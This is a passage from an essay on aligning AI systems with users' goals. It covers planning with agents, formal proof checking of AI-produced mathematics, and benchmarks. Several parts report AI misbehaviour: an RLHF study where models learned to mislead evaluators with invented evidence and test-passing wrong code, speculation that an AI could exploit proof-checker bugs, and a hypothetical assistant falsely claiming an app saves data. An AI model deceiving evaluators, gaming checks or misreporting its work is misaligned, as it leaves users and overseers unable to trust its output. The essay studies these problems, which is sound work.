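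Google DeepMind's team had made a similar move away from full reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to Smith in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Cammarata has not given up on that goal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks are hopelessly tangled. He reports that after ordinary design improvements, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer of an image model were easy to interpret, up from almost none. He calls his view a working hypothesis.

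The shift may matter less for process alignment than it seems, because a user rarely needs a complete account. A reliable translation of the one consideration that decided an answer would often be enough. But so far these tools mainly let developers see inside the model. The user of the TODO app can't inspect a model's activations, and reading them wouldn't by itself let the user change anything.

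### Planning together

Users of AI agents usually get a plan. *Magentic-UI* (2025), for example, describes a system that shows an editable plan and waits for the user to accept it. Its designers hoped this would clear up ambiguous requests, use people's planning skills and let them watch the agent less closely afterwards.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (Gaole He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested shared planning with 248 people on six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some participants could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both and the rest could do neither. Being involved helped people repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution, but it also took more mental effort, made them less confident in their decisions and, in some tasks, made the plan worse. It didn't make them better at judging when to trust the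 outcome, perhaps because plausible plans misled them.

The agent in that study ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is now very old, and turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action. If a step described two actions, the agent could miss one. An edit that made sense to a person could therefore break the plan. This is another example of the Process Gulf, even though the plan was written in plain English.

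Zeyu He, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, had thirteen people from a research lab repair plans drawn as boxes joined by arrows, to compare basic and advanced controls. The basic controls let them edit boxes by hand, or comment on the whole plan and have the AI rewrite it. The advanced controls also let them comment on a selected part, and merge or split steps with the AI's help. The researchers expected the extra controls to produce better plans, but participants did slightly better without them. However, the merge and split commands took less mental effort than editing by hand.

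Participants also trusted the AI-assisted features more as the session went on, and they checked results less because they grew tired. Claude Code users' approval habits change with experience too, but here checking declined within a single session.

A separate benchmark helps explain why precise control can backfire. The researchers damaged correct plans for solving maths problems and gave an AI exact instructions for repairing them. They then ran the plans that could be reassembled and counted the correct answers.

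| How the AI revised the plan | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Rewrote the whole plan | 84.0% |
| Rewrote the selected part, with the whole plan in view | 65.7% |
| Rewrote the selected part, seeing only that part | 54.5% |
| Wrote a list of edits for the system to apply | 55.3% |

The last figure excludes 53 of 250 cases in which the system couldn't apply the list of edits. If those count as failures, the rate drops to about 44%. Lists of edits worked well for rewording a single step (91%, against 86% for a full rewrite) but badly for adding one (27% against 86%), because an early mistake threw off the edits that followed.

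A full rewrite was the method most likely to produce a plan that worked. Changing one step often requires changes elsewhere, and an AI that may edit only the selected part can't make them. But people in the study thought of a full rewrite as a gamble, like "rolling a dice", with some reason: it sometimes changed parts they hadn't mentioned, while the narrower methods left the rest of the plan alone. Full rewrites may also be less accurate in practice, because real users' instructions are less exact than the benchmark's.

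Plans can also change while an agent is working. In an early study for *Plover* (2026), a tool for steering agents that operate graphical interfaces, people struggled to follow these changes and to see how their own interventions affected the work. Plover therefore shows a history of revisions and labels the current plan as draft, proposed or locked.

*Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) argues that coding agents still give users little control during a task. It recommends that agents offer the user a choice wherever real alternatives or commitments arise, instead of asking for a yes or no once the plan is complete. For the TODO app, the agent would ask whether to store the list on the phone or on a server, since this affects privacy and is tedious to reverse, but it could choose the function names itself.

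## Evaluation alignment: checking and understanding the result

An agent that asks the right questions and lets the user decide where the data goes can still write code that loses the data. Evaluation alignment, the last of Terry and colleagues' three parts, means helping the user assess the output against their goals, efficiently and effectively. Its two levels are verification support, which helps the user check that the output does what they wanted, and comprehension support, which helps them understand the output itself. For the TODO app, verification might mean closing and reopening the window to check that the list is still there. Comprehension would mean knowing how the code stores the list, and therefore what would happen if two people edited it at once.

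People need more help checking some outputs than others. Anyone can see whether a picture has a dog in it, but an AI system can produce hundreds of lines of code in seconds, and reading them takes much longer. Terry and colleagues list four aids for code: comments, a plain-language explanation, a diagram of how the parts fit together, and a run of the program in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do no damage. Sometimes extra outputs also help users understand a result. If someone uses PromptPaint to blend two painting styles, the system could also make a picture in each style alone. If one of those looks wrong, the user knows that the model can't produce that style and so can't blend it with another.

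Running the code in a sandbox shows what it does, but comments and explanations usually come from the same system that wrote the code, so they may repeat its mistakes.

### A part of alignment or a test of it?

In 2023 Terry and colleagues called this part "evaluation support", the last words of that version's full title. In the revision they renamed it "evaluation alignment", which makes the three names match. The old name was arguably more accurate. If alignment means getting a system to produce the outcomes people intend, checking tells the user whether the app keeps the list but doesn't change whether it does.

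The new name has some merit, though. Checking one version helps to align the next, because a user who notices that the list has vanished will ask for a fix. The user may also want to be able to check the result. An accountant who has to sign a set of accounts, for example, can't use correct figures that she can't trace. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) go further in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, arguing that a model fails at evaluation alignment whenever its correct answers leave users unable to verify them. That seems right for the accountant but too strong for someone who wants a birthday rhyme.

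Users' confidence is a poor measure of success, because a system that makes bad output look good will also raise it. A better measure is whether users accept the right outputs and reject the wrong ones.

### From referees to proof checkers

Mathematics is a good place to test the two levels, because a proof can be correct even if nobody understands it. Terry and colleagues cite the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement packs equal balls more densely than the pyramid grocers use to stack oranges. Thomas Hales's proof depended on long computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who concluded after four years of work that they could not certify it.

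This example is now out of date, because Hales went on to lead a project that rewrote the proof so that a computer could check every step. His team finished in 2014. The software used for this is called a proof assistant. A mathematician, or now an AI system, writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small core program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the ones before. As Lee (2026) puts it in *(auto)formalization, but why*, a successful check establishes the formal statement relative to the axioms and assumptions used.

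Formally checking a proof used to be slow. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze proposed doing this for one of his own theorems, and a large team took until July 2022 to finish. AI systems now often produce a proof and its formal version together.

The Hirsch conjecture illustrates how checking has changed. It concerns polytopes, which generalize polygons and polyhedra to any number of dimensions. The diameter of a polytope is the number of edges on the shortest path between its two most distant corners. Hirsch asked whether this is always at most *n* − *d*, where *n* is the number of flat sides and *d* the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and its opposite corners are three edges apart, so its diameter equals the limit. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a polytope whose diameter exceeds it. Allamigeon, Canu and Strub (2023), in *A Formal Disproof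 of the Hirsch Conjecture*, verified a counterexample by Santos and others in the proof assistant Coq. The computer worked out all the corners and edges and measured the diameter, using an algorithm they had proved correct.

Santos's polytope exceeded the limit by only about 5%, so it left open a weaker claim, the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that some polynomial in *n* and *d*, perhaps a very large one, always bounds the diameter. In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*, Kalai (2026) recalls running an open collaboration in 2010 that tried to settle the conjecture. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, checked in another proof assistant, Lean.

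Nobody could check this construction by listing corners, because its smallest polytope has about 10<sup>10<sup>19</sup></sup> dimensions, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI model and reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*. Lean had to check a general argument instead. Huiberts, who works on this kind of problem, wrote "I have not looked at the proof" but believed the result because of the Lean certificate. Twelve referees could not become that confident about the Kepler proof in four years.

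### What a proof checker can't settle

Lean can verify that a proof proves the formal statement. Someone still has to check that the statement matches what the mathematicians meant, so specification alignment comes up again at the end of the process.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural two-line version in Lean uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, that version is false.

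People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more worrying, because its proof will pass. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers of AI mathematics, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never said otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that the code verified the proof of the conjecture.

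A Lean expert can usually compare the two statements quickly, but not if the theorem uses concepts that Lean's standard library lacks. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. The best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a wrong definition would probably have made the statement false.

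The checker can also have faults. Past bugs in Lean's kernel allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, thinks a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit the remaining ones. He saw no sign of this happening. When he wrote in late November, nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong.

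Even running the check can be hard. Anthropic asked the Xena blogger to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own machine ran out of memory, and he could make no claims about the proof until Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Finally, a certificate may not cover the proof that people read. OpenAI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", meaning they sometimes give a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reported that the Lean check of the proof "all but guarantees its correctness". But Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) found in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one.

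These two reports are compatible, because the formal proof can establish the theorem while the paper beside it makes a different argument. The difference matters mainly to readers who want to know why the equations blow up, not just whether they do, because they may be studying an argument that no computer has checked. Bastounis and colleagues show that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. Their result is about methods that must work on every text, so it doesn't stop an expert from comparing one paper with its formal version.

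### Understanding a proof that is known to be right

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The result implies that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. The company's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) says that its system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day and that the proof checker Lean accepted it.

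Scott Aaronson, who posed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, had not yet understood the proof when he wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (Aaronson, 2026). His reasons for believing it were that it had a Lean certificate and that human experts had gone through it and understood it.

Four of those experts then wrote up the proof for others in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They arrange the argument in four main steps and relate each to earlier work. They also prove a weaker version of the result, with worse exponents, to bring out the key ideas. This version is useful only to readers who want to understand the proof, and would be a step backwards for anyone who only wants verification. They used Anthropic's public models in the process, so AI helped with comprehension as well as discovery.

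They were unusually well prepared because they had settled a special case themselves that August. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous claim about how the prime numbers are distributed, will take longer. Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a general form of it in November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean. Reading them at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only once they can explain and reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years.

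In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that believing a result because Lean accepts it is "basically an appeal to authority". He believes such results, but says he doesn't know they are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. Lean is a better authority than most, since other people can rerun the check and it doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. But Lean's acceptance of a proof gives mathematicians nothing to reuse on the next problem, and the ideas in a proof are often more valuable to them than the theorem.

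It is safer to treat understanding an output and verifying it as separate. Terry and colleagues call comprehension a much stronger requirement than verification, which suggests that anyone who understands an output has also verified it, but the mathematical cases don't quite fit this. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. A reader could have followed the main idea of such a paper and still missed the wrong sign. Reading can sometimes achieve both. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be exactly one unit apart, and outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

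### How well people check AI's work

Most of what people ask AI systems for has no kernel to check it, so they have to rely on their own judgement, and training can make that harder. Jiaxin Wen and others tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people a few minutes to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, or its solutions to programming problems. They compared the same model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and measured how often people accepted wrong answers:

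$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers that people accepted}}{\text{all wrong answers}}$$

After training, the model was no better at the tasks, but people approved more of its answers. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they approved, rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Nobody had trained the model to deceive, but on the reading questions it had learned to back up wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. Some of its programs were harder to read, and some were wrong but passed all the tests the evaluators had thought of.

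The models were small, and people with more time would presumably have caught more errors. But if people reward answers that convince them, training will favor convincing answers, whether or not they are correct, even if the model has no particular skill at deception.

Developers can also train models to write answers that are easier for people to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others at OpenAI trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could check. The solver sometimes had to write correct solutions that the checker would accept and sometimes wrong ones that would fool it, while the checker learned to tell them apart. People with limited time then became more accurate at judging the solutions written to help, and less accurate at judging those written to fool the checker. Training for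 correct answers alone had made solutions harder for people to follow, but it produced a more accurate solver than this method did.

Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person chooses the winner. Geoffrey Irving and others proposed it in 2018 as a way to train AI. Akbir Khan and others tried it in 2024 on questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. The debaters could quote passages that the judges knew to be genuine, which gave the honest side an advantage it wouldn't have in every dispute.

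More recently, Vishwarupe and colleagues audited 16 benchmarks and found that none scores whether a model helps users check its answers. To see whether current models offer this help, they gave three frontier models four different sets of instructions and had people rate 180 conversations blind. Instructions to help the user verify the answer raised one model's score to the maximum but had no measurable effect on another's, so adding a line to the prompt is not a dependable remedy. The ratings also cover only what the models offered, and a user may ignore a list of uncertainties or find it reassuring for the wrong reasons.

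### Code that works and code a maintainer would accept

Tests are the usual way to verify code, and an AI system can write them along with the program. A test runs the code on one case and compares the result with the expected one. For the TODO app, one test might add a task and check that it appears, and another might delete it. Passing the tests shows only that the program works in the cases somebody thought to include.

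A maintainer, the person responsible for a shared body of code, decides whether to merge a change, which makes it a permanent part of the project. That decision depends on more than whether the change works today. The app would pass its tests even if the agent had rewritten six unrelated files, ignored the project's conventions, or stored the tasks in a way that makes due dates very hard to add later.

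*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that the coding company Cognition built around this decision. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects wrote tasks based on their own code, spending over 40 hours on each, and defined what they would merge. The criteria cover correctness, the quality of the tests, style, and whether the change stays within the task. Some criteria are blockers, meaning that a maintainer would reject a change for failing one. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and the others get a weighted score based on the criteria they meet.

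Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, set a higher standard than version 1.1, with reference solutions that change 67% more files and 89% more lines.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

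Six models that were within eight points of each other on the old version are up to 22 points apart on the new one. The new tasks are both bigger and more strictly graded, so the figures can't show how much of the difference comes from the stricter grading. In November Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2.

A score of 45% doesn't mean that maintainers would accept 45% of the changes. The average would be 45% if five of ten changes failed a blocker and scored zero while the other five scored 90%, but also if all ten cleared the blockers and averaged 45% on the weighted criteria. The benchmark predicts maintainers' decisions from standards they wrote in advance, rather than recording their actual decisions. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, so it has a stake in what people consider good code.

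Even so, the benchmark is closer to evaluation alignment than a set of tests is, because it starts from what a particular person would need to accept the work. It also shows how much knowledge it takes to judge that work. Cognition says that models struggle to respect unstated constraints and to anticipate the long-term effects of their changes. The user of the TODO app, who can't program, is no better able to notice those problems than the model is.

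### Whether the gulf can close

Terry and colleagues call the difficulty of verifying and understanding an AI's output the Validation Gulf. Norman meant designers to be able to bridge his two gulfs, but Terry and colleagues warn that as AI systems match and then surpass human experts, the Validation Gulf may become theoretically impossible to bridge completely for many combinations of user and task.

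Most people already can't check their dentist's work, but this isn't very alarming because they rely on other dentists to do it. The serious problem is AI output that no human could check, even with training and time.

A user can ask an AI for a program and a proof that it meets a formal specification, then have a proof checker check the proof. This is possible even though, as Terry and colleagues point out, the correctness of arbitrary code is undecidable, which means that no single procedure can give the right verdict on every possible program. The proof can also be longer than anyone could read. If someone produced a formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that long, a computer could still check it. Size and difficulty are therefore not decisive obstacles to verification.

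The method does need a goal that somebody can state exactly. "The list is still there after the window closes" can be made precise, unlike "the app is pleasant to use" or "this plan will be good for the town in twenty years". People might most want help from a system cleverer than they are with questions like the last one. Jan Leike and others proposed training AI assistants to evaluate parts of such work, so that a person judging a novel could read summaries of how each character develops. This helps if the assistants are honest and the quality of the whole shows in its parts, but a novel can have well-drawn characters and still be dull.

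How well people can understand an AI's output depends partly on how much they can learn. AlphaGo's Move 37 against Lee Sedol baffled Go experts, and only detailed analysis convinced them that it was excellent. The chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions also picked up some of its ideas, but they saw only concepts that a weaker version of the program had been able to learn. Many of the concepts the weaker version couldn't learn were probably meaningless, but any meaningful ones may be concepts that people can't learn from a stronger system, at least by this method.

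Lack of time could keep the gulf open before any limit of the human mind does. OpenAI says its models spent an average of three hours on each of the 722 results it released in October, or about 90 days in total if done one after another. Four years were not enough for referees to check the Kepler proof. Even if mathematicians could understand every new proof, they will have to choose which ones to read.

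## How the components fit together and what they leave out

Terry and colleagues tie each part of alignment to one step of the interaction cycle, but in practice the parts overlap. A user may settle the goal and then the method before checking the result, but checking it often changes the goal.

### From two gulfs to three

In Norman's example, a letter-writer has to turn "Improve the appearance of the letter" into a series of edits, and the gulf of execution covers all of that work. When someone asks an AI system for a better-looking letter, the system makes the edits, which splits the gulf in two. The Specification Gulf is the difficulty of getting the system to understand what "better-looking" means, and the Process Gulf covers how the system makes the edits.

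The Process Gulf also covers part of Norman's gulf of evaluation, because people use the steps behind a result to judge it, as teachers do when they ask pupils to show their working. The rest of the gulf of evaluation becomes the Validation Gulf. Norman mainly wanted users to know what state a machine was in, whereas the Validation Gulf concerns output that may be too long or too specialised for the user to judge.

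Terry and colleagues name two ways to narrow these gulfs, both of which change the system. Developers can improve the model, as they did when they trained early language models to follow instructions, and designers can improve the interaction, for example by having the system ask questions. Norman also expected users to move closer to the machine through training and practice, which Terry and colleagues discuss much less.

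### One feature can do several jobs

The pseudocode in Liu and colleagues' spreadsheet tool helps with specification, process and evaluation at once. When the journalist reads that the tool counted "STS", she learns how it interpreted her request and how it calculated the averages, and she can see why Acaba's figure is wrong. The line between specification and process is partly a matter of convention. Terry and colleagues count blending two prompts in PromptPaint as specification and switching prompts partway through generation as process, although both change the instructions the model receives.

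The four sets of instructions that Vishwarupe and colleagues tried on three models provide some evidence on whether the parts can vary separately. The questions were medical, legal and technical, and twelve of the 15 left out something important. Raters scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on whether the model clarified the request, let the user steer the process, and helped the user check the answer. On the twelve incomplete questions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged:

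| Instructions to the model | Specification | Process | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Clarify the request first | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Propose a plan and wait for approval | 1.17 | 1.50 | 0.33 |
| Help the user check the answer | 0.25 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

The score for help with checking rose without affecting the other two scores, so verification looks separable. Specification and process seem harder to separate, because asking the model for a plan improved both. Asking for a plan improved specification more than telling the model to clarify the request did, perhaps because planning exposes missing information. But each average covers only twelve conversations, and the other two models didn't show this pattern.

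### Criteria drift

A deeper problem with separating the parts is that people often work out what they want by judging results. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this while testing EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, such as "contains no hashtags", and writes several possible checks for each. Meanwhile, the user marks a sample of outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match those grades.

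They measured agreement with a formula that combines *C*, the share of bad outputs that the checks catch, and *F*, the share of good outputs that they wrongly reject:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2C(1-F)}{C + (1-F)}$$

In a trial on 100 product descriptions, the checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones, for a score of about 66%. This scoring treats the user's grades as fixed correct answers, much as a reward model treats a rater's choices as evidence of a fixed score.

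The researchers then watched nine people with experience building products on language models use the tool. The model under test, GPT-3.5-Turbo, had listed up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets. Participants had up to 40 minutes to build checks while thinking aloud, and the researchers interviewed them afterward.

Their standards kept changing as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two of them first rejected any list that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more lists they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to decide whether that broke the rule against hashtags.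 "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said.

Two people graded outputs before choosing any criteria, and the problem still occurred. One participant twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades, so the answer key included grades they no longer agreed with. Participants' ratings of how well the finished checks matched their grades ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

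People can therefore finish a specification only after some evaluation, and a user who revises the goal after seeing the output may have done nothing wrong. The TODO app user who realised they wanted due dates is a simple case. The proper-noun example is harder to interpret, because the participants may have realised that their rule was too strict, or they may have lowered their standards to suit a mediocre model, like the user who gave up on syncing the list after three failures. Showing them a better model's output would help distinguish these explanations, because people who had settled for less would presumably return to the stricter rule.

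It's also unclear whether criteria eventually settle. Shankar and colleagues suspect that they often don't, because they depend on the outputs people see, much as courts keep refining legal standards as new cases arrive. But their sessions were short, and participants had to restart the process in EvalGen to add a criterion. Teachers revise their marking schemes in a similar way and still finish marking, so criteria may settle enough to be usable in some cases.

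One response is to develop the specification and the tests together. Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, had 16 university students write instructions for an AI moderator of a campus forum or a restaurant review site. Their tool generates borderline comments, prompts the user to explain any verdict they disagree with, and suggests a revised instruction. It adds each comment the user labels to a permanent test set. After ten minutes' work, participants labelled 20 real comments, and the moderator's verdicts matched their labels better than when the same people had written instructions and tests by hand (an F₁ score of 0.69 against 0.56, p = 0.024). Nine of the 16 put concrete examples in their instructions when using the tool, compared with two without it.

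This fits the idea that people specify better while judging examples. However, the hand-written condition also lacked the suggested revisions, so we can't tell from the study how much of the improvement came from the growing tests. In a simulation, Lee and Kahng replaced the users with programs that followed fixed policies. Accuracy rose from 41% to 52% in the first round of revision, then more slowly to 59% by the seventh, where it levelled off. They point out that real users, unlike the programs, may keep changing their policies.

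### Three parts in two directions

Shen and colleagues divide alignment by who adjusts, while Terry and colleagues divide it by what the adjustment is about. The table below crosses the two divisions, which neither paper does, and uses the TODO app as its example.

| | The AI system adjusts to the person | The person adjusts to the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| **Specification** | The assistant asks whether the list should survive when the window closes. | The user learns that the assistant can't publish the app in a phone store, and that it won't think of offline use unless someone mentions it. |
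| **Process** | The assistant stores the list on the phone because the user wants to keep it private. | The user learns to ask for one feature at a time and to step in when the assistant starts changing unrelated files. |
| **Evaluation** | The assistant supplies a short test: add a task, close the window, open it again. | The user learns that the buttons usually work and the dates often don't, and checks the dates after every change. |

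Terry and colleagues discuss the whole left-hand column but mainly the top cell of the right-hand one. Shen and colleagues' human direction covers the bottom-right cell best, since it includes AI literacy, calibrated trust and learning to criticise AI. They also discuss changes in how people work, but don't say which step of the cycle those changes affect.

The middle right cell gets the least attention. Terry and colleagues cover what a user needs to see of the process, but not how the user's way of working changes. Anthropic's figures on approvals and interruptions in Claude Code belong in this cell, as does the finding that programmers learned less because they let an assistant do their debugging. Neither proposal includes a way to measure whether a change in routine is good or bad.

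Benchmarks cover even the left-hand column unevenly. Of the 16 that Vishwarupe and colleagues audited, one explicitly scores how a model handles incomplete requests and five touch on it. Only one even partly addresses the user's control over the process, and none scores help with verification. The audit didn't include HiL-Bench or SWE-Clar, which both test whether agents ask for missing information, so the gap on incomplete requests is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

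The table can't show movement between cells. Criteria drift, for example, crosses two rows because it begins when a person evaluates an output and ends when they change the specification. The right-hand column can also include undesirable changes, such as giving up on syncing the list.

### Other ways to divide alignment

Researchers who train AI systems usually divide the problem differently. *AI Alignment*, a survey by Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), describes a popular division into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the goal or reward the designers wrote down matches what they wanted. Inner alignment means that the trained system's behaviour reflects that goal rather than another. The survey notes that critics find the terms ambiguous, and that some think the division creates needless difficulty by requiring solutions to problems a safe system might avoid.

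In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others at DeepMind proposed dividing AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification means defining the system's purpose correctly, robustness means that the system keeps to that purpose under unexpected conditions or attack, and assurance means monitoring and controlling it while it runs. Their "specification" is broader than Terry and colleagues' and mostly concerns what designers build into a system. In Terry and colleagues' sense, the user and the system agree on a specification for each task.

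Ji and colleagues prefer to divide alignment into forward and backward alignment. Forward alignment is training, which covers both learning from feedback and keeping what was learned intact when conditions change. Backward alignment is gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. What people learn in the backward phase feeds into the next round of training, in a cycle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) still uses these terms, and counts monitoring, adversarial tests and governance as backward alignment because they limit harm even when a system is imperfectly aligned.

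To compare the divisions, suppose a user asks for a TODO app that saves its list. The assistant builds one and says the app saves the list, but the list disappears when the user closes the window. During training, raters clicked around each app for a minute without ever closing the window, and rewarded the apps that looked finished.

| Division | Where the failure belongs | What it suggests fixing |
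|---|---|---|
| Specification, process and evaluation alignment | Evaluation: the user accepted an app that didn't do what they had asked | Give the user a quick way to test the app |
| AI to humans, humans to AI | Both: the developers rewarded the wrong thing, and the user didn't know to check | Improve the feedback and teach users where the assistant fails |
| Outer and inner alignment | Outer: the reward didn't match what the designers wanted | Reward apps that keep their data |
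| Specification, robustness and assurance | Specification, and assurance if nobody monitored the assistant's apps | Correct the objective and watch for lost data |
| Forward and backward alignment | Forward, under learning from feedback, and backward, because testing missed it | Retrain the assistant and test it better before release |

Now suppose the raters did close and reopen every app, but only in a browser. The assistant learned to make apps that pass this check, which ensures that the list is saved in a browser but not on a phone. The failure now falls under inner alignment, robustness, or learning under changed conditions. Nothing changes for the user, who still loses the list and could still discover the problem with a quick test. If the user had never mentioned keeping the list, however, Terry and colleagues would treat the problem as one of specification, even though its cause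 in training would be the same as before.

These ways of dividing alignment are useful to different people. A developer deciding what to retrain needs to know whether the reward was wrong or the system learned something else from a good reward. A designer can decide what to put on the screen only after finding out whether the user didn't express what they wanted or didn't notice that the app had ignored it.

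The training divisions aren't always easy to apply either. Ji and colleagues give the example of a model trained to be helpful, honest and harmless that sometimes gives detailed harmful answers. If raters would have marked those answers down, the model has learned the wrong goal. If raters would have rewarded the answers for being helpful, the model is exploiting a faulty reward. An outsider who sees only the answers can't tell which of these problems the model has.

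### Whether testing a model is enough

All of these divisions leave open what a developer has to test before calling a system aligned. In May 2026 Vishwarupe and colleagues argued that tests of a model can't settle how well aligned it will be in use. They write the behaviour of a system in use, *B*, as

$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

*M* is the model. *S* is the scaffolding around it, which includes its instructions, memory, tools and interface. *C* is the context, meaning who uses it, for what, and under whose supervision. Their argument then runs as follows:

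1. Behaviour in use depends on the model, the scaffolding and the context.
2. A test of the model alone ignores the scaffolding and context or holds them fixed.
3. In real use they vary from one product to the next.
4. These variations change behaviour that matters for alignment.
5. Two products built on the same model can therefore behave differently in ways that matter, although the model has only one test score.
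6. So the score alone can't establish how well aligned either product is.

For example, two medical assistants can use the same model but respond differently to a question about a drug interaction. One answers straight away. The other has instructions to ask about the patient's history, current medicines and allergies first, and won't make a recommendation without them. Tests of the model alone can't distinguish the two assistants, because the model is the same in both.

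The first three premises are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mostly on the fourth. Claude's scores in the earlier table support it, but the other models responded differently. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 whatever the instructions. Llama 4 Scout did best with no special instructions, at 1.25, and fell to 0.50 when told to help users check its answers. A company that copied the instructions that worked for Claude might gain nothing or make another model worse.

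This evidence is useful but limited, because only the instructions varied, no real users took part, and two of the three models were already old. GPT-4o's flat scores may also be partly due to the questions or how the instructions were worded, since the model can respond to instructions of this kind. In a conversation outside the experiment, which Vishwarupe and colleagues print to illustrate the method, GPT-4o is told to support verification, and it states its confidence, lists its assumptions and suggests a blood test.

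Vishwarupe and colleagues answer several objections. One is that companies already measure their products in use. They reply that clicks and retention measure whether a product meets the company's goals, not whether users can check its output. Another is that laboratories can compare only the results of model tests, because every product is different. They reply that researchers could compare models using the same few sets of scaffolding.

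The best objection, which builds on that reply, is that the argument sets too high a standard for evidence. A test with standard scaffolding still leaves out the context, so by the same reasoning it can't establish how a particular hospital's assistant will behave. Strictly applied, the argument rules out every test except observing the hospital itself, and even that would provide little evidence about next year's patients. Engineers don't hold evidence to this standard. Car buyers can learn from a crash test even though it doesn't reproduce every road. Likewise, a hospital would want to know if a model tended to report failed bookings as successful, whatever instructions the hospital planned to add.

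Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that tests of models are useful for what they measure, and mainly ask researchers to say which model, scaffolding and context their evidence covers. This request is reasonable despite the objection. But they are wrong to add that evidence from a simpler level gives an upper bound on what a system will achieve in use. Their own data contradict this, because Claude helped users far more with the right instructions than without them. Scaffolding can make a system perform better or worse than its model's test score suggests.

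### Who and what the three parts leave out

Terry and colleagues' account assumes one person using one system, and the cycle is complete when that person approves. This makes the account easy to apply, but it also means that an interaction can succeed on specification, process and evaluation and still do harm.

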